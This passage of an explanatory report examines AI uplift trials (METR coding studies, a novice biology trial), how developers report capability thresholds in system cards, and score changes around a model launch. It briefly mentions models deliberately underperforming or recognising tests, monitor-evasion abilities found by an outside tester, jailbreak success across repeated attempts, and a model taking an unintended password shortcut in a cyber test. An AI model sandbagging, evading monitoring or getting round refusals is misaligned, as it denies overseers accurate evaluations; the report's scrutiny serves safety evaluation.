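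Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) avoided all six of these underclaims. The headline includes "some" and "experienced", and the first sentence adds that the developers were working on code they knew. Allwork.Space's *AI Tools Backfire, Dramatically Slowing Down Senior Programmers, New Study Finds* (2025) covered the same report with a stronger headline, but the interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, which does not support "dramatically".

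The Register's headline, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, left out the developers' experience, their familiarity with the code and the date of the tools. Read literally, it is the first claim in METR's table. The Decoder (2025) used almost the same headline but wrote that AI coding "can" make developers slower, and one sound trial is enough to support that claim.

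Fortune presented the result as a challenge to the belief that AI makes workplaces more efficient. A trial of 16 developers can't settle whether that's true of workplaces in general. But it does give a reason to doubt the belief insofar as it rests on workers' own impressions, since these developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 39 percentage points.

### The follow-up trial that developers avoided

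METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the estimates with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

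A minus sign means that tasks took less time. METR's post calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently taking −18% for another slowdown. *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that instead credited METR with finding an "18% productivity boost". METR did not claim this, and its interval includes zero. The arithmetic is also wrong, because someone who needs 18% less time per task completes 22% more tasks per hour.

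The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

This can hide a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 32.6, a saving of 18.5%. If the developer holds back the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of 5%.

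Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how much time a task had taken.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are likely too low. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI really would have saved the most time on the tasks developers left out. Developers chose those tasks by how much they expected AI to help, and the first trial found that such expectations can be badly wrong.

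*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on an online forum, tries to measure the possible bias. It estimates an overall speedup of 6% from METR's data, or about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

The change from +19% to −18% also cannot be attributed to better models alone. The first figure covers 16 developers, and the second covers only ten of them. Those ten had also had months to get used to AI tools, and they chose different tasks and were paid at a lower rate.

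METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It has also turned to surveys, and in May METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased both their speed and the value of what they produced, while warning that respondents find such questions hard to answer accurately. The distinction between speed and value matters because AI may lead people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped, and a trial that times a fixed list of tasks does not count that as a gain.

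### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology, and biological capability thresholds often refer to this kind of help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks. Together, the tasks used safe substitutes to model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

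The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

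So few people finished that two more completions in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it above the other group's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

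Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which tests for convincing evidence that AI helps. The statistical test starts by assuming that it doesn't. The result was P = 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. This gives no reason to reject the starting assumption, but it doesn't confirm it either, because the result would often have been non-significant even if AI did help. For example, a trial with two people in each group would almost never find a significant difference, whatever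 the AI could do.

No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of "no difference". Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They assume that the true difference is larger than the margin, and claim equivalence only if the data rule this out in both directions. Usually, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin.

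If the concern is misuse, researchers may only need to rule out an increase, so a one-sided test is enough. Suppose they would tolerate an increase of up to three percentage points. Hong and colleagues' data can't rule out a larger one. If AI made no difference and 6% of both groups finished, a trial would need about 775 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase above three points, at the usual 5% error rate. That is ten times the size of theirs, which was the largest of its kind.

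Choosing the margin requires judgment about harm as well as statistics. An increase of three percentage points from 6% means 50% more successes, and how much that matters depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success could do. Choosing the margin after seeing the data would prove little, because one can always find a margin wide enough to fit the interval.

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. This accurately describes the observed four successes against five. But the interval includes a more than doubled completion rate, so the sentence is too strong as a claim about the models' effect, unless such an increase would not count as substantial. In their discussion, they write more carefully that the low completion rates limit what can be concluded from the result.

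### An estimate of 1.4 times

Participants succeeded more often at the separate tasks than at the full sequence, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Despite its lower P value, this second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was one of several and attendance was not randomized.

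Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that on a typical task of this kind, people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed at a task without AI, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with it, with an interval from 15% to 52%.

The ratio of 1.42 is some evidence that AI helps beginners. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that AI made no difference or did harm. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it also includes 2.5, so the result doesn't show that AI gives no worrying help. Hong and colleagues say the result probably rules out an average effect above 2.62. They also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools or more practised users could do better.

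The estimate is also post-hoc, meaning the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced too few completions. They tried other versions of the model and got broadly similar overall estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

In the same model, the estimated ratio for the whole core sequence is 1.32. Multiplying the single-task ratio of 1.42 across the three core tasks would give about 2.9, which is wrong because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next.

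At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks, more people in the AI group than in the control group also reached the step. These results are not independent, because the same people took part throughout and had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones. When the researchers modelled this progress directly, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that AI helped beginners get further, but very little evidence about whether it helped them finish the tasks.

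### The same model with different people

Becker and colleagues' developers gained nothing from AI partly because they were already so good at the work. Hong and colleagues' beginners may have been held back by knowing too little. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a beginner may not notice such errors. An expert could have corrected the answers or asked better questions. Uplift therefore depends on both the AI system and the people using it, so a trial with one kind of user is weak evidence about another.

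How the beginners used AI may have mattered too. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of AI did not do detectably better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

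The kind of task also affects uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. This fits the idea that AI helps more with analysis than with laboratory work. But the 4.16 measures accuracy on questions and the 1.42 measures success in a laboratory, so comparing them does not show how much more AI helps with analysis.

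### A comparison of two 2026 models

In November, the AI company Reflection reported a trial of its new model, Beam, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and evaluators scored the plans against a list of 14 elements. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection wrote that, because of the small sample and a significant outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift".

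That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small sample with an outlier doesn't support a conclusion in either direction. A comparison between two models also can't show whether either gives uplift. If both helped people a great deal and by the same amount, the difference would be zero. Testing for uplift requires a group that works without AI.

The comparison could still help with a narrower decision. If people can already use Kimi K3, Reflection needs to know how much risk Beam would add, so it should measure the difference between the models. A trial would need enough participants to rule out an important difference, and a paper exercise would not show whether anyone could carry out the plan. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

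## Developers' safety reports and reporting standards

Reflection drew its conclusion about uplift in the report published with its model. Most large developers publish a similar document, usually called a system card, describing their tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. The safeguards depend partly on the test results. OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

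An underclaim in a research paper misleads readers, but in a system card it can also leave people without a safeguard, because a developer that wrongly places a model below the threshold has no reason to add the protection. Overclaiming can lead to unneeded safeguards, which can burden legitimate users. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks on GPT-6 Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

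A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two errors. Suppose that a dangerous model would do harm *L* without safeguards, that safeguards would prevent all of it, and that putting them on a harmless model costs *C*. If the model is dangerous with probability *q*, the safeguards are worth having when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If leaving a dangerous model unguarded would do 99 times as much harm as guarding a safe one needlessly, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify safeguards. A developer can therefore be right to guard against a capability that its model probably lacks. The developer then needs to announce the safeguards without claiming that the model has the capability.

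### Four ways to report a threshold

| Wording | What the developer asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model has the capability | A demonstration that matches the threshold's definition, with its conditions |
| Treated as reached, as a precaution | The safeguards will apply, whether or not the model has the capability | A reason for suspicion |
| Cannot rule out | The available tests no longer show that the model lacks the capability | The tests that the model passed, and what passing them leaves open |
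| Not reached | The model lacks the capability | Failure, after serious elicitation, on tasks that any model with the capability would pass |

Safety reports often pair "cannot rule out", which describes the evidence, with "treated as reached", which describes a decision. Alone, "cannot rule out" conveys very little, since it is true of any untested model. It becomes informative when the developer names a test that earlier models failed and this one passed. As a precaution, a developer can treat a threshold as reached even without a test result. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

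A conclusion of "not reached" needs the strongest evidence. Twenty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and they are weak evidence if the testers gave the model poor tools or if it refused to try. A dangerous capability can also look absent because the model recognises the test or deliberately underperforms, so a developer that relies on failures should report how it checked for both.

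### GPT-5.3-Codex and three tests that could only rule High out

OpenAI defines High capability in cybersecurity as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to attackers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in this field but below High. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High.

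OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company looked at past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It therefore chose one test for each skill. A model that lacks any of the skills can't be High, so failing one test rules out High. Passing all three does not establish it, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, were less cluttered than real ones and had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

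GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, after GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability but could not rule it out. This wording works well here because readers can see which evidence changed.

On CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model can break into web applications with real flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The difference was larger on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8.

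A model passed a scenario on the simulated networks if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials, so a model with a 5% success rate per trial would pass 56% of the time. This rule suits a search for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can also try again, but a pass rate of 80% does not mean the model succeeds in 80% of its attacks. OpenAI lists a pass rate of 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, or 7 of 15 scenarios, but its table has no result for that model on four of them. On the 11 scenarios with results, the rate was 64%.

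OpenAI also had to decide how to treat unintended solutions. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to crack a faulty encryption system, but it found the password in traffic from a logging service that the testers had left exposed. METR counts such shortcuts as failures when it measures time horizons. OpenAI described this one as realistic attacker behaviour, which is reasonable in a test of how dangerous a model is, because a real network may also leak passwords. OpenAI then fixed the exposure, and the model found the intended flaw.

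The security company Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex with up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and restarted the model when it stopped early. The model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. On three other groups of challenges it scored 86%, 72% and 53%, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the older model in a different harness, so the two can't be ranked by these scores. The zero on CyScenarioBench gives some reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, and OpenAI's cautious wording is consistent with that doubt.

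Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". He left out the caution, which turned a decision about safeguards into a claim about what the model could do.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, citing preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met it.

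A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.

The most striking score, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, is also the weakest evidence. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the flaws are old enough to have been in the training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

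OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog article, gives Astra's score on this version as 39%. If that is right, the fall from 100% partly reflects how much the original test rewarded recall, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Astra used two previously unreported flaws, which it could not have memorised from public reports.

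Tests on real software bear more directly on the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without contributing ideas. It could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a test on an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

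These successes show that Astra can break into some hardened targets. They are weaker evidence for "many", because OpenAI describes two targets and withholds their names while the makers repair the flaws. Irregular's results are evidence of a broader ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

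OpenAI does not explain why the two sets of results differ. Its experts may have allowed more time or computing, or the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". The finding that Astra "meets" the threshold therefore involves judgement about how many systems are enough. That judgement is sensible given the consequences of the two errors, but the finding doesn't show that Astra can break into every well-protected system.

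The finding also concerns the model with its cyber abilities available. OpenAI notes that its published results reflect a restricted access programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two names for one model to mark a similar division. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

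### How Anthropic argues that a threshold is not reached

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It uses the same verb for Claude Sonnet 5.5, writing on its website that it is "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". With this wording, Anthropic commits to the corresponding protections but leaves open whether it thinks the models have these capabilities.

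Another threshold covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not cross it, because the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated their progress. In September, Anthropic again found that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it found no sustained doubling of research speed.

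Evidence about a company's own research is more relevant to this threshold than a benchmark score, because it concerns the work itself, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Employees may misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the developers in METR's first trial did, and nobody outside the company can repeat a year of its research without the model to compare the results.

Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold because it did worse on every automated test of AI research than Claude Mythos 5, which had not crossed it either. The argument needs little new evidence, and it works if the tests cover the abilities that matter and the finding about Mythos 5 was correct. Any mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to every model that Anthropic clears this way.

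In its finding on weapons, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is more useful than reporting only "not reached", because readers learn which finding is most likely to be wrong. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the policy Anthropic adopted in February puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk.

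A finding can also depend on when the company last edited the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The newer text requires the model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist appears harder than assisting a moderately resourced team, so a model that has not reached the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

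Low scores may also result from what the developer chose to train the model on. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the Opus 5 card, thezvi writes that the model is weaker at cyber offence and biology partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. "Not reached" then applies only to the released weights, not to a version that someone had trained further on those subjects.

### Refusals, safeguards and outside testers

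Scoring a refusal as a wrong answer can hide a capability that the model has. For the biology tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI reports the ordinary score, which counts refusals as wrong, and a second score that counts them as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out. The table applies all three rules to OpenAI's tests. The middle column, which leaves refusals out, is calculated from the other two.

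| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab procedures) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab procedures) | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers leave out), Astra answered the equivalent of 38 correctly and declined 16. OpenAI's rule counts those 16 as correct, which raises the score to 90%, and its statement that Astra passed three of the four thresholds depends on this. The 90% is an upper bound, which is the right figure for deciding on safeguards, but reporting it as what Astra knows would be an overclaim. OpenAI attributes much of the jump in adjusted scores to more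 frequent refusals, not to better knowledge of biology.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used a different method and tested both Astra and a helpful-only version, which it had not trained to refuse. Neither version crossed the threshold on any of four tests of biological prediction. In one test, the model had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75.

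The tests are simpler than designing a pathogen, so failing them is some evidence against the harder ability. But OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra, the stronger model, also scored 0.0% on an older test of protein binding, on which Sol had scored 7.6%. This suggests that something other than biological skill affected the result, and OpenAI is retiring that test.

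Both OpenAI cards describe elicitation in more detail for cybersecurity than for biology. For Astra's biology tests, OpenAI says in general terms that it tried various prompts and harnesses. It correctly calls all its results a lower bound on what the model could do, but an outsider cannot tell from this how far the model's true ability might exceed that bound.

A refusal rate for single requests does not show how often someone would succeed after several attempts. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is not an estimate of the risk, because real attempts are not independent and the product has further filters. But it shows why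 OpenAI also reports, for other jailbreak tests, how often the model resists a whole series of attacks.

Among the outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute stated the limits of its testing most carefully. It found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. It added that it had limited time, had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitoring, and had not completed its tests of longer tasks.

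### The launch figures that changed

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, along with an announcement comparing the model with its rivals. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours, and some later changed back.

| Test and model | First copy, 3 September | Later that afternoon | 4 September |
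|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the figures would be its best estimates. It said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy. The company had also taken the page down for a while. It first attributed this to a software bug, then to an internet outage, and then said it could not disclose the reason. It said the reason was unrelated to the scores.

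The evidence is more mixed than TNW's view that the changes mostly favoured Astra. Doubling Sol's score on ExploitBench narrowed Astra's lead, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical test. The hallucination rate fell by similar amounts for both OpenAI models, which suggests a change in how OpenAI ran or graded the test. Even so, the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7, so a reader who looked at the ratio would have formed a much better impression of Astra.

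Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described a practice called "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions to raise their scores. They also complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions and about 0.6 with 5,000. Without the number of questions, readers cannot tell whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance would produce.

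According to a disclaimer in the announcement, each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the maximum raises scores even if nobody repeats a run. If six effort levels are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The rule may also explain why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists but 99.99% in the announcement, since ARC Prize's best result with the Provider Adapter did not come from maximum effort.

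Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI was not surprised that figures changed so close to a launch, because the model, its settings and the grading are often still changing then. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. System cards already come close to this. On 22 September, OpenAI added a dated entry to Astra's card saying it had corrected medical scores after finding a faulty setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a log, dated two days after publication, that corrects the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test from maximum to high. Readers of OpenAI's announcement, however, had to rely on archived copies to see what had changed.

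### What reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society. The checklist covers why the test matters, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, how the model and people performed, and what the developer concluded. Under the checklist, a developer should, for example, state in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If a detail could help an attacker, they suggest showing it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

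STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so a developer could report a bad test perfectly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the STREAM checklist to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide for evaluators more generally, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The voluntary guide covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark that fits the question to analysing and reporting the results. It advises evaluators to estimate statistical uncertainty, share the details of the test and qualify their claims accordingly. It does not cover trials with people, such as the biology trial of Hong and colleagues.

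The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers how companies evaluate models as well as how they report the results. It applies to the most capable models, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They commit to running rigorous evaluations and to drawing out the model's capabilities well enough to avoid underestimating them, at least matching what a realistic attacker could do. They also commit to giving evaluators suitable access and time and, with some exceptions, to using independent evaluators. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. A regulator may therefore be able to check a "not reached" finding that outside researchers cannot.

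None of these standards can fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, and many set out to measure something like "reasoning" without a clear, agreed definition. If a developer uses such a benchmark in its system card, its results have the same gaps, however fully it reports its own runs.

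### Astra's biology report against the STREAM checklist

TroubleshootingBench is a good test to check because it is one of the three on which OpenAI based its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. Scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, introduced errors into them and described the failed result. The model has to say what went wrong. The marks below come from comparing the card's biology section with STREAM's one-line questions. McCaslin and colleagues' full scoring guide might give different marks.

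| STREAM item | Reported? | What OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Yes | Help for novices with practical laboratory work |
| Results that rule the capability in or out | Partly | A threshold of 36.4%, but no rule for combining the four tests |
| Example question and response | No | Only the kind of error, such as poor mixing technique |
| Number of questions | Yes | 156, from 52 procedures |
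| Question type and scoring | Partly | Short answers, with no scoring method |
| Origin and checking of grading criteria | Partly | Experts reviewed the questions |
| Grader (three items) | No | Neither human nor automatic graders described |
| Exact model version | Partly | "Astra", without a version identifier |
| Safeguards during the test | Partly | A score adjusted for refusals |
| Elicitation | No | A general statement for all tests |
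| Representative score | Yes | 48.44%, or 63.46% adjusted |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | No | Neither appears in the prose |
| Other test conditions | Partly | The adjusted score only |
| Human sample and recruitment | Partly | 12 independent experts with PhDs |
| Human scores and differences from the AI test | Partly | The 80th percentile only |
| How the experts worked | No | No time limit, tools or pay |
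| Overall conclusion, tied to evidence | Yes | Three of four tests above threshold, so High as a precaution |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Partly | Laboratory trials might |
| Predictions of future performance | No | None |
| Time to interpret results before release | No | None given |
| Disagreements about interpretation | No | None described |

Some of the omissions affect the result. No whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives 48.44%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit, but it does not say which. If the 156 questions are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 56%, above the threshold of 36.4%. But each procedure supplied three questions. If a model tends to get all three right or all three wrong, the test has closer to 52 independent questions, and the interval widens to between 35% and 62%, which includes the threshold. Counting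 refusals as right would still put Astra well above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. With 12 experts, the usual method places the 80th percentile between the third- and fourth-best scores, so two people largely determine it. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI described the 54% baseline in February as the experts' consensus score and in September as their 80th percentile. A consensus score uses the most common answer to each question, while the 80th percentile is the score of one unusually good expert. Astra scores below 54%, but if a later model reaches it, OpenAI will need to say whether that model matched the group's consensus or an individual expert.

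## What models say about their own abilities

When users ask a model what it can do instead of reading a system card, the answer is usually fluent but is weak evidence of what the model can or can't do.

A model learns about AI from text written before its training data ends. Unless it can search the web, a new model asked what AI can do has to rely on text about earlier, weaker models. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a list on a personal website, gives 30 September 2024 as the end of GPT-5's training data and 7 August 2025 as its release date. If time horizons double every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, they grow by a factor of about 2.7 in those ten months. Ai2, a research institute, points out that a model's effective cutoff may be earlier than the advertised one, which would make the gap wider.

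In most experiments where researchers ask models about specific tasks, the models overstate their abilities. Old information about a fast-improving technology should lead models to understate them, but this is an inference from how models learn, not a measured effect.

A model without persistent memory also has no record of past sessions from which to count its successes, while a programmer who claims to fix most bugs can remember fixing them. The model may also lack information about its harness, since the same weights may run with a search tool in one product and without one in another. Unless the prompt lists the tools and explains what the software saves, the model's statements about them are guesses.

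### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers test self-prediction by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task and then checking whether it does. The estimates are well calibrated if they match the success rates, so that the model succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. They discriminate well if the model gives higher estimates to the tasks it solves than to the ones it fails.

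The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. Pick one solved task and one failed task at random, and call the model's estimates for them *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Then

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models each solve five of ten tasks. The first estimates a 50% chance of success on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its estimates are useless for choosing which tasks to hand over. The second estimates 90% for each task it solves and 80% for each it fails. It is 35 points too confident on average, but its AUROC is 1. Anyone who has seen its record can treat an estimate of 80% as a sign that the model will probably fail.

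In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, though the predictions were less well calibrated there. The study tested question answering, not agent tasks, where success can depend on dozens of actions.

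### Coding contracts

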